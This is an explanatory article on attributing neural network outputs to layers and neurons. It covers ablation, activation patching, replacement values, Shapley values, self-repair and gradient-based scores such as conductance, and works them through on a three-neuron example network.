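# Attributing a neural network's output to its layers and neurons

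## What it means to explain one part of a network

Component attribution is a family of methods for dividing a neural network's output among its internal parts. A method takes one input and one output, such as a photograph and the network's score for "sports car", and gives each part a number that is positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it. A part can be as small as a neuron or as large as a layer. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares component attribution with feature attribution, which scores the pixels or words of the input, and data attribution, which scores the training examples. All three use much the same techniques (altering something and recording the change, computing gradients, fitting a simple linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they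 score.

Researchers usually look inside a network because input scores leave a good deal unexplained. A map of influential pixels may show that the roof of the car mattered, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it doesn't show how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer. Attribution methods also work on internal representations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and this warning applies there as well.

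### The parts of a network

A neural network transforms lists of numbers in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies its input list by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. One common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry in a layer's output list is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. Many image networks also use convolutional filters. A filter applies one small set of weights at every place in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map.

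The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the change in the output per unit of change in the neuron's activation, for a very small change. If the gradient of the "sports car" logit with respect to some neuron is 2, raising that neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Computing gradients takes little compute because one backward pass yields them for every neuron. However, they only describe how the output changes near the current activation, and switching the neuron off may have quite a different effect from the one the gradient suggests.

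Today's language models are transformers, and their layers have more internal structure. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. First comes an attention block, made up of several attention heads working in parallel; each head computes, for every position, how much weight to put on other positions, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. Then comes an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network), which treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back to the original length. Writing r for the residual stream on entry to the layer, and leaving out a normalisation step, the formulas that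 Barez and colleagues give come to this:

r′ = r + Attn(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′), where MLP(r′) = W₂ σ(W₁r′ + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. Because each block adds its output without overwriting anything, the residual stream at the top of the network is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, say this additive structure is what allows researchers to break a prediction into contributions from individual components. However, an early block's output is also part of the input to every later block, so the early block indirectly affects what the later ones add.

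### Three questions about one prediction

Cutting a network at a hidden layer divides it into two parts. The lower part, L, turns the input x into that layer's activations, and the upper part, U, turns those activations into the output, so the output is U(L(x)). Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call such a cut a "slice" in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. The cut helps distinguish three questions, each of which has a name in Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch. The definitions below follow Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*.

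| Question | Captum's name | What gets the scores | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drove the output? | Primary attribution | Input features | The output, through L and U together |
| Which inputs drove a hidden neuron? | Neuron attribution | Input features | One neuron's activation, through L |
| Which hidden neurons drove the output? | Layer attribution | All neurons in one layer | The output, through U |

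The terms "layer attribution" and "neuron attribution" are easy to misread. Layer attribution measures how much each neuron in a layer contributed to a prediction, rather than giving the layer a single total. Neuron attribution does not measure a neuron's contribution to the prediction.

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes the neuron and layer variants as, in most cases, slight modifications of the primary algorithms. Saliency, for example, takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input. With a small change to the code, it can take the gradient of a hidden neuron's activation instead, which measures how sensitive that neuron is to the input. A method that multiplies each input by its gradient can, with a similarly small change, multiply each hidden activation by its gradient. The result then supports a different claim, about how much each neuron contributes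 to the output.

The answer to one of the questions can be used to ask another. Leino and colleagues looked in a middle layer of VGG16, an image classifier, for the feature map with the most influence in favour of "sports car" over "convertible". They then computed which pixels influenced that map. In most of the photographs, these pixels lay on the top of the car, where a hard-topped sports car differs from a convertible. An input map for "sports car" alone picked out the car much less sharply.

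### Encoding a concept and affecting an output

Research on neurons in language models developed around a fourth question, what a neuron has learned. Two works from 2021 show how the two lines of research were related.

*Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*, a May 2021 tutorial by Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, divided the subject in two. Fine-grained interpretation matches neurons, singly or in groups, with concepts that people understand, such as past tense or negation. Causation analysis studies what neurons, layers and input features do for a particular prediction, with methods such as integrated gradients and conductance, a gradient method designed for hidden neurons. One of the tutorial's planned questions was which of a model's knowledge it uses for a specific prediction, and answering this requires both kinds of analysis. The outline set aside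 ninety minutes for fine-grained interpretation, sixty for causation analysis, and ten for combining them, which probably reflects how separate the two literatures were then.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, an August 2021 survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, defines a neuron as "the output of a single dimension from any neural network component". In the base version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, a layer's output therefore has 768 neurons and an attention head's output has 64. The survey distinguishes focused neurons, each of which learns a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. A scoring method that examines neurons one at a time may miss every member of a group. Testing all possible groups by switching them off is computationally intractable.

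The survey sorts the methods into five families. Visualisation means inspecting a neuron's activations on example sentences by eye. Corpus-based methods gather statistics on which words or sentences make a neuron fire. Probing-based methods train a small classifier to predict a concept from activations. Causation-based methods connect neurons with the model's prediction. The fifth, miscellaneous family covers generating text that maximises a neuron's activation, factorising or clustering activations, and searching for neurons that behave alike across several models.

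In the survey's comparison table, only the causation-based family of methods gets a "yes" for causation. The family has two entries: ablation, which sets a neuron to zero or another fixed value, and a 2021 method by Dai and colleagues, which uses integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that express a given fact. The criterion is fairly weak. It requires an interpretation to be connected with the model's prediction, so a gradient-based score meets it even though computing the score involves no intervention on the neuron. Researchers in this field often use "causation" to mean little more than a connection to the output.

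Dividing the network into L and U helps to show why encoding a concept differs from affecting the output. To say that a neuron encodes a concept is to make a claim about L, namely that the neuron's activation varies with the concept, so an observer could recover the concept from the activation. Whether the neuron affects the output depends on U, and means that the output would have been different if the activation had been. L may produce information that U does not use, and U may depend heavily on a neuron whose activation matches no concept that anyone has thought to look for. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) observes that most published descriptions of neurons are about the relation from input to activation. A neuron with the caption "fires on dogs" may or may not affect whether the network answers "dog".

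Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both what activations encode and how they affect the output in the same network. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. To measure encoding, they trained probes to read the total count from the vectors at individual image patches. To measure the effect on the output, they used activation patching. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed, copied a patch's activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes on patches containing shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the activation of a single shape that was present in both images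 changed the answer from one to two.

The architecture partly explains this. A vision transformer of this kind takes its answer from a classification token, and an image patch can influence that token only through attention in later layers, few of which remain near the top. The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge in both directions, but it used one small model and artificial images, with patching on 20 image pairs, so the layers where they diverge are specific to that case.

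Other studies have found similar gaps. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined puzzle-solving networks on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Simple probes recovered many task variables from the activations, but removing the directions the probes had found had weak effects, comparable to those of random controls. In a 2019 study of translation networks, described in a survey by Sajjad and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they captured grammatical and semantic categories and, separately, by an unsupervised measure of importance. Ablating the top neurons in the unsupervised ranking did more damage. Many of those neurons tracked simple properties such as a word's position in the sentence, punctuation and conjunctions.

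A strongly active neuron is not necessarily an influential one. Leino and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16, setting the rest to zero, and measuring how well the network then recognised a single class. For chainsaws, the full network found 14% of the examples. It found 71% with the best selection by a gradient-based influence measure, and 21% with the best selection by average activation. Selecting by influence gave better results for all five classes they report. Selections by influence could match the full network with as little as 1% of the neurons, whereas selections by activation needed at least half.

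An attribution score can rank a neuron first without indicating what the neuron responds to, as the survey acknowledges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also separates causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may establish that the output depends on a component, but several different accounts of what the component does could predict the same drop in performance. A full explanation of one part of a network would thus have to establish what drives the part, what it contributes to the output, and what operation it performs. Attribution to neurons and layers addresses the second of these.

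### Choices that come before any score

To say how important a neuron is, one must first choose the number to explain, the situation to compare with, and the unit to credit. Hu and colleagues treat such measurement choices as part of the evidence, and note that activation patching results can vary with both the metric and how the comparison input is made.

The output metric is the single number being explained. For a classifier, it could be the logit of the predicted class. The softmax probability is less convenient because it can rise when a competitor's logit falls, even if the evidence for the class is unchanged. The difference between two logits is a narrower metric, which helps explain why the network ranked one class above another rather than why it detected the class at all. A neuron that responds to wheels may raise the "sports car" and "convertible" logits equally, in which case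 it correctly scores high for the "sports car" logit and zero for the difference.

Saying that a part contributed something implies a comparison with a baseline, a case in which its contribution was missing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines attribution relative to a baseline input that stands for absence and, ideally, gives a neutral prediction. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues list black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices, and caution that the user must choose carefully. Inside the network, the baseline may be an activation of zero, the neuron's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a matched input that differs in one respect, like Huang and Chang's image with one shape removed. A matched input makes the comparison most specific, but any method that swaps one activation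 for the other gives no credit to a neuron with the same activation on both inputs, however much the network relies on it in both cases.

Leino and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as part of a broader choice of which inputs to average the gradient over. These inputs can be a single photograph, all the photographs of a class, or the intermediate images along a straight line from a baseline to the photograph. The last option yields a measure close to integrated gradients.

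Papers define the unit more loosely than the other two choices, though it looks like the easiest of the three. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block, together with the weights leading in and out of it. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) counts each row or column of the weight matrices as a neuron, in attention blocks as well as MLP blocks. This includes neurons that help determine where a head attends but carry none of the content it moves. Oikarinen and colleagues accept any single number computed from the input, including a filter's channel or a weighted combination of many neurons. Two lists of "the top 100 neurons" may therefore rank quite different things. "Neuron" here has the broad meaning used by Oikarinen and colleagues, which suits attribution best because one can take a gradient of, or intervene on, any single number inside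 a network. "Component" means anything that gets a score, whether a neuron, a filter, a head, an MLP block or a whole layer.

Some neurons make better units than others. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which makes these neurons "more likely to be independently meaningful", according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The residual stream has no such operation on its individual dimensions, so a concept there may just as well lie along a direction that combines hundreds of them. Even MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against larger and smaller units, which seems right, though it takes a lot of work.

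Explaining a language model also requires choosing whether to score each neuron separately at every token position or add up its scores over the sentence. A neuron has a separate activation at each position, so the 9,216 neurons at the outputs of BERT's twelve layers have 184,320 activations for a sentence of twenty tokens. Scoring each position separately shows where in the sentence a neuron mattered. Adding up the scores gives a shorter list, but a neuron that raises the output at one word and lowers it at another can have a total near zero.

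### A network with three hidden neurons

A very small network makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Network A has one input x, one hidden layer of three neurons, and one output F:

h1 = x, h2 = x, h3 = 3x

F = min(h1 + h2, 1) − 0.1 h3

The first term is the sum of h1 and h2, capped at 1. Real networks can compute this cap, because min(s, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). They often saturate in this way, so that beyond some point, more evidence for a conclusion doesn't change the output.

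The input is x = 1, the baseline is x = 0, and the output metric is F. Going from the baseline to the input raises the activations of h1 and h2 from 0 to 1 and that of h3 from 0 to 3. The change to be explained is the increase in F from 0 to min(2, 1) − 0.3 = 0.7.

Two of Captum's three questions are trivial here because x is the only input, so it gets all the credit for the output and for each hidden neuron. Asking what the neurons encode does not distinguish them either, since each of the three determines x exactly. The choice of baseline, however, makes a large difference. As x rises from 0, the sum h1 + h2 reaches the cap at x = 0.5, where F is 0.85. Beyond that point only the h3 term changes, and F falls. With x = 0.5 as the baseline, the change to explain would be −0.15 instead of a gain.

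With the baseline at 0, the remaining step is to divide the 0.7 among the hidden neurons. h3 has by far the largest activation, but it lowers the output. Only h1 and h2 raise the output. They are identical, and together they supply twice as much as the cap lets through, so either could have reached the cap without the other. The formula alone does not determine how to share the credit between them. Each scoring method gives a definite answer about which of the three neurons mattered most, but the methods do not all give the same answer.

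## Measuring a neuron's effect by changing it

The most direct way to find out what a neuron contributes to an output is to change its activation, rerun the rest of the network and see how the output changes. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a network's causal structure exactly, can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable. The hard parts are choosing the intervention and interpreting the result.

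### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation takes one input and compares two runs.

1. Run the network on the input and record the output metric.
2. Run it again on the same input. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with a fixed value, such as zero.
3. Let the later layers compute from the altered activation, and record the metric again.
4. Compare the two numbers. If the metric fell, the component was supporting the output, and if it rose, the component was holding the output down.

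Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Record how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
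4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The two prompts have the same grammar and both ask for a location, so patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the landmarks. If the other prompt were an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, patching would find where the model represents the language and could completely miss the components that recall the fact.

Patching can go in either direction. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the original activation is necessary. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether that activation is sufficient. Ablation is similar to noising, since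 it also damages a working run.

Both methods need a separate forward pass for each component. For the neurons at BERT's layer outputs, that is 9,216 passes for a single sentence, or twenty times as many to score each neuron separately at twenty token positions. These passes only measure the effects of changing one component at a time. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that because components interact, a complete account would require intervening on every subset of n components, which would take 2ⁿ passes. Researchers therefore tend to start with large components and move to smaller ones, or use gradients to estimate all the single-component effects at once.

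### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero is often a suitable value for removing a ReLU neuron's contribution, because such a neuron outputs zero whenever it is inactive. Other components may never output zero. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to 5 on every input. It carries almost no information about the input, but the later layers learned their weights with that 5 in place, so setting it to zero may badly distort the output. The neuron would then get a high score even though it acts only as a constant.

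Mean ablation avoids this by using the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs, 5 in this case. But the average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input chosen at random, so the value is one that does occur, but it carries information about the wrong input. Counterfactual replacement takes the activation from a matched input, as in the Louvre example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that used zeros, means and values from other inputs, and cites the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that could occur.

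Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's value can do damage. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, such as a value that resembles the neuron's value for some other input. The new value may instead conflict with everything else the later layers receive and put them in a state that never arose in training, and the output can then collapse for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's role.

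To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm over a whole task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond the damage from a* must come from spoofing.

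They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The table gives their results for attention heads and MLP blocks.

| Replacement | Value used | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
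|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | Activation on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | Average activation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | Activation on a matched input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | Least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Zero ablation also makes the ranking of components less reliable, since it agrees least with counterfactual replacement on which ones matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needs to keep more components to perform well if the rest are set to zero than if they are set to their means.

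Counterfactual replacement requires someone to design matched inputs for each task, and for many behaviours no good match exists. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched inputs, but the constant it substitutes depends on the task, and the method was designed to score a component's importance for a task rather than for one prediction.

### How corruption and metric change the result

In 2023 most groups that used activation patching corrupted prompts in their own way and chose their own metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to study systematically how much these choices mattered. They compared two kinds of corruption. One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

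The method of corrupting the input greatly affected the results for factual recall. An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a peak in those layers with noise, but when they swapped tokens instead, the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out. They did not conclude that the noise result was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

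Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments suggest how noise affects a model. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small, known as name movers, copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. When one name was swapped for another, the heads still worked but attended to the other name. Under noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the clean activations of the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the normalised logit difference with swapped names (1.04, where 1 is the clean run), but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Noise had apparently disrupted other parts of the mechanism too, and it made one head that helps with the task look harmful.

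The metric matters most for components that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted IOI runs with swapped tokens, the probability of the original correct name averaged only 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. For this reason, measuring probability missed one of two known harmful heads, although the logit difference showed it clearly. The results also depended on which token was corrupted. Changing the second mention of the subject revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique.

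Zhang and Nanda recommended corrupting prompts by swapping tokens and measuring the effect with the logit difference. They tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but later work has largely followed their recommendations. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda described Gaussian noise as little used. They also preferred the logit difference, but warned that a model given a corrupted prompt usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this error.

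Arora and Acharya's team tested their method in 2026 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses matched counterfactual inputs and a normalised logit difference. There is less agreement on which values should replace a neuron's activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) score neurons with sentence pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measure the difference between the logits for "are" and "is". But to test a selected set of neurons, they set all the others to their mean values.

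### Network A: neither necessary nor useless

In network A, F = min(h1 + h2, 1) − 0.1 h3, which is 0.7 at x = 1. All three activations are zero at the baseline x = 0, so zero ablation and noising from the baseline are the same operation here.

| Run | Intervention | F before | F after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | Set h1 to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| x = 1 | Set h2 to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| x = 1 | Set h1 and h2 to 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
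| x = 1 | Set h3 to 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| x = 0 | Set h1 to 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| x = 0 | Set h2 to 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| x = 0 | Set h3 to 3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Someone who ablated the neurons one by one would conclude that only h3 matters and that it does harm. Someone who patched them one by one into the baseline run would credit h1 and h2 with 1.0 each. Both sets of measurements are correct, because h1 and h2 can each reach the cap alone, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

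Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, for which denoising is the better tool. Noising works better for an AND gate, where the output needs both components, because removing either one breaks the output but restoring only one doesn't repair it. They give the example of a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. Real networks contain both arrangements, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated activations.

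Mean ablation can mislead further in network A. If x varies evenly between 0 and 1, h1 and h2 each have a mean of 0.5. Setting both to their means makes their sum 1, which is the cap, so F stays at 0.7 and even the pair appears to contribute nothing.

The single-neuron effects also fail to divide up the output, because they don't add up to 0.7, the change to be explained. With positive scores meaning support for the output, ablation gives scores of 0, 0 and −0.3, for a total of −0.3. Patching gives 1.0, 1.0 and −0.3, for a total of 1.7.

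### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the output exactly among the neurons. The calculation starts with every neuron at its baseline and switches them to their actual activations one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

Three neurons can be switched on in six orders. In three of them, h1 comes before h2 and raises F by 1.0. In the other three, it comes after h2 and adds nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. The same is true of h2. Since h3 lowers F by 0.3 in every order, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3, which add up to 0.7. The score of 0.5 is a fair share, but it doesn't predict the result of any experiment on h1 alone, because switching h1 changes F by either 1.0 or nothing.

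Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to the filters of image networks. For a network of n filters, the value of filter i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of other filters. V(S) is the network's performance when only the filters in S work normally and the rest are fixed at their mean outputs, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou chose the formula because it is the only way to divide the performance among the filters that meets three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable filters get the same score, and if the metric is the sum of two metrics, each filter's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

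Exact computation is infeasible for all but very small networks. Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 17,216 filters before its final layer, so there are 2^17,216 sets to evaluate. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They remove filters from the full network in a random order and record the drop in performance after each removal. Two shortcuts each reduce the computation about tenfold. First, once performance falls below a threshold, they count the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. Second, they keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain.

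Inception-v3's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered it from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters had no effect. Removing the top thirty filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy as much as removing the top sixty by conductance, a gradient method. This comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, since they are themselves averages of the effects of removing filters.

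The metric V can be almost anything. For a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou set V to its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, then removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining. They also trained a version of the network with dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random filters during training. The Shapley values in this version were closer to zero, but removing the thirty filters with the highest values still ruined its performance.

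The problem of replacement values is severe for Shapley values. Most of the sets in the formula hold a large part of the network at its mean values, so the average includes many networks that behave nothing like the original.

### Self-repair

Removing h1 from network A doesn't change h2's output. In a language model, however, later components may change their outputs in response to an ablation and partly compensate for it. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look unimportant.

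McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held as they were. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on 15 other prompts and the later layers are free to respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

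To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effects of the later layers again after each ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear relation with the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variance. Wang and colleagues, who had noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022, suspected that dropout during training was the cause, but McGrath's model had been trained without dropout.

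A small ablation effect means different things under the two responses. If a backup takes over, the original component did contribute to the output in the normal run, and the ablation understates that contribution. If a later layer was already cancelling 70% of what the component added, removing the component takes away only the remaining 30%. The ablation then measures the net contribution correctly, while the direct effect overstates it.

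*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

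Part of the explanation is that the model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this growth offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the factor on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while resample ablation reduced it on about 91% of them. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the remaining compensation, and these neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

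So self-repair may be largely a side effect of putting models in unnatural states. However, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

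Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's output and measured how the next layer responded. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and weakening it reduced the opposition. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's contribution shifted to point in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this last response may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. But the cancellation in ordinary runs can't be an artefact of ablation, because those runs involve no ablation.

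Self-repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda think the most important heads will generally still stand out, because importance is concentrated in so few of them. Components near a cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified, especially where the amount of repair varies between components.

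## Scoring hidden neurons with gradients

Calculating gradients takes far less compute than ablating neurons one at a time, and researchers have used gradients to score hidden neurons in several ways. The formulas look alike but rank even the three neurons of network A differently.

### Four scores for the same neuron

Let hⱼ be the activation of neuron j in some layer, x the input and x′ the baseline. Two of the scores use points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 to 1. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, these points are darker copies of the photograph.

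Leino and colleagues defined internal influence as the average gradient over any chosen distribution of inputs. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared the version that averages along this line with their own measure, conductance. The table gives the formulas and the scores for network A at x = 1 with the baseline at 0, where the change to explain is 0.7.

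| Score | Formula | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | hⱼ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient times activation | hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ, at x | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Internal influence | ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conductance | ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The gradient used to compute these numbers is 1 for h1 and h2 until α = 0.5, where their sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. For h3 it is −0.1 at every α.

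Ranking the neurons by activation puts h3 first, although h3 lowers the output. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so it can't show that the neuron lowers the output.

Gradient times activation fails because of saturation. At x = 1 the sum is past the cap, so the gradients of h1 and h2 are zero, and the two neurons that produced the output get no credit. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden value y = 2x and an output printed as max(y, 1), where they clearly mean min(y, 1). The score can also be too large. Suppose the next layer computes max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1. (The paper puts the input just below the threshold in its version of this example, where the gradient is in fact zero.)

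Internal influence avoids the saturation problem by averaging gradients over the whole line, but it leaves out how far each neuron moved. Its score of −0.1 for h3 is the effect per unit of activation, and h3 rose by three units. Its sign can also be wrong. If h = −x and the output is h, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The gradient with respect to h is +1, so internal influence is +1, while conductance is −1.

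Leino and colleagues reject the premise of these objections. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a neuron, from influence, the output's sensitivity to it, and see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in output. They also proved that the average gradient is the only measure that meets three conditions:

- In a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient.
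- Two models whose gradients for an input agree everywhere on the distribution give that input the same influence.
- Influence over a mixture of distributions is the matching mixture of influences.

Two more conditions extend the result to hidden neurons. By the first condition, −0.1 is the correct answer for h3.

This defence is fair if the score is meant to measure sensitivity, but weaker if it is meant to rank neurons. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its activation, and doubling its outgoing weights compensates, so the network still computes the same function. This rescaling doubles the neuron's internal influence but leaves its conductance unchanged.

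### Deriving conductance

Conductance comes from integrated gradients, which gives input feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Any effect of xᵢ on the output passes through the neurons of the hidden layer, so by the chain rule

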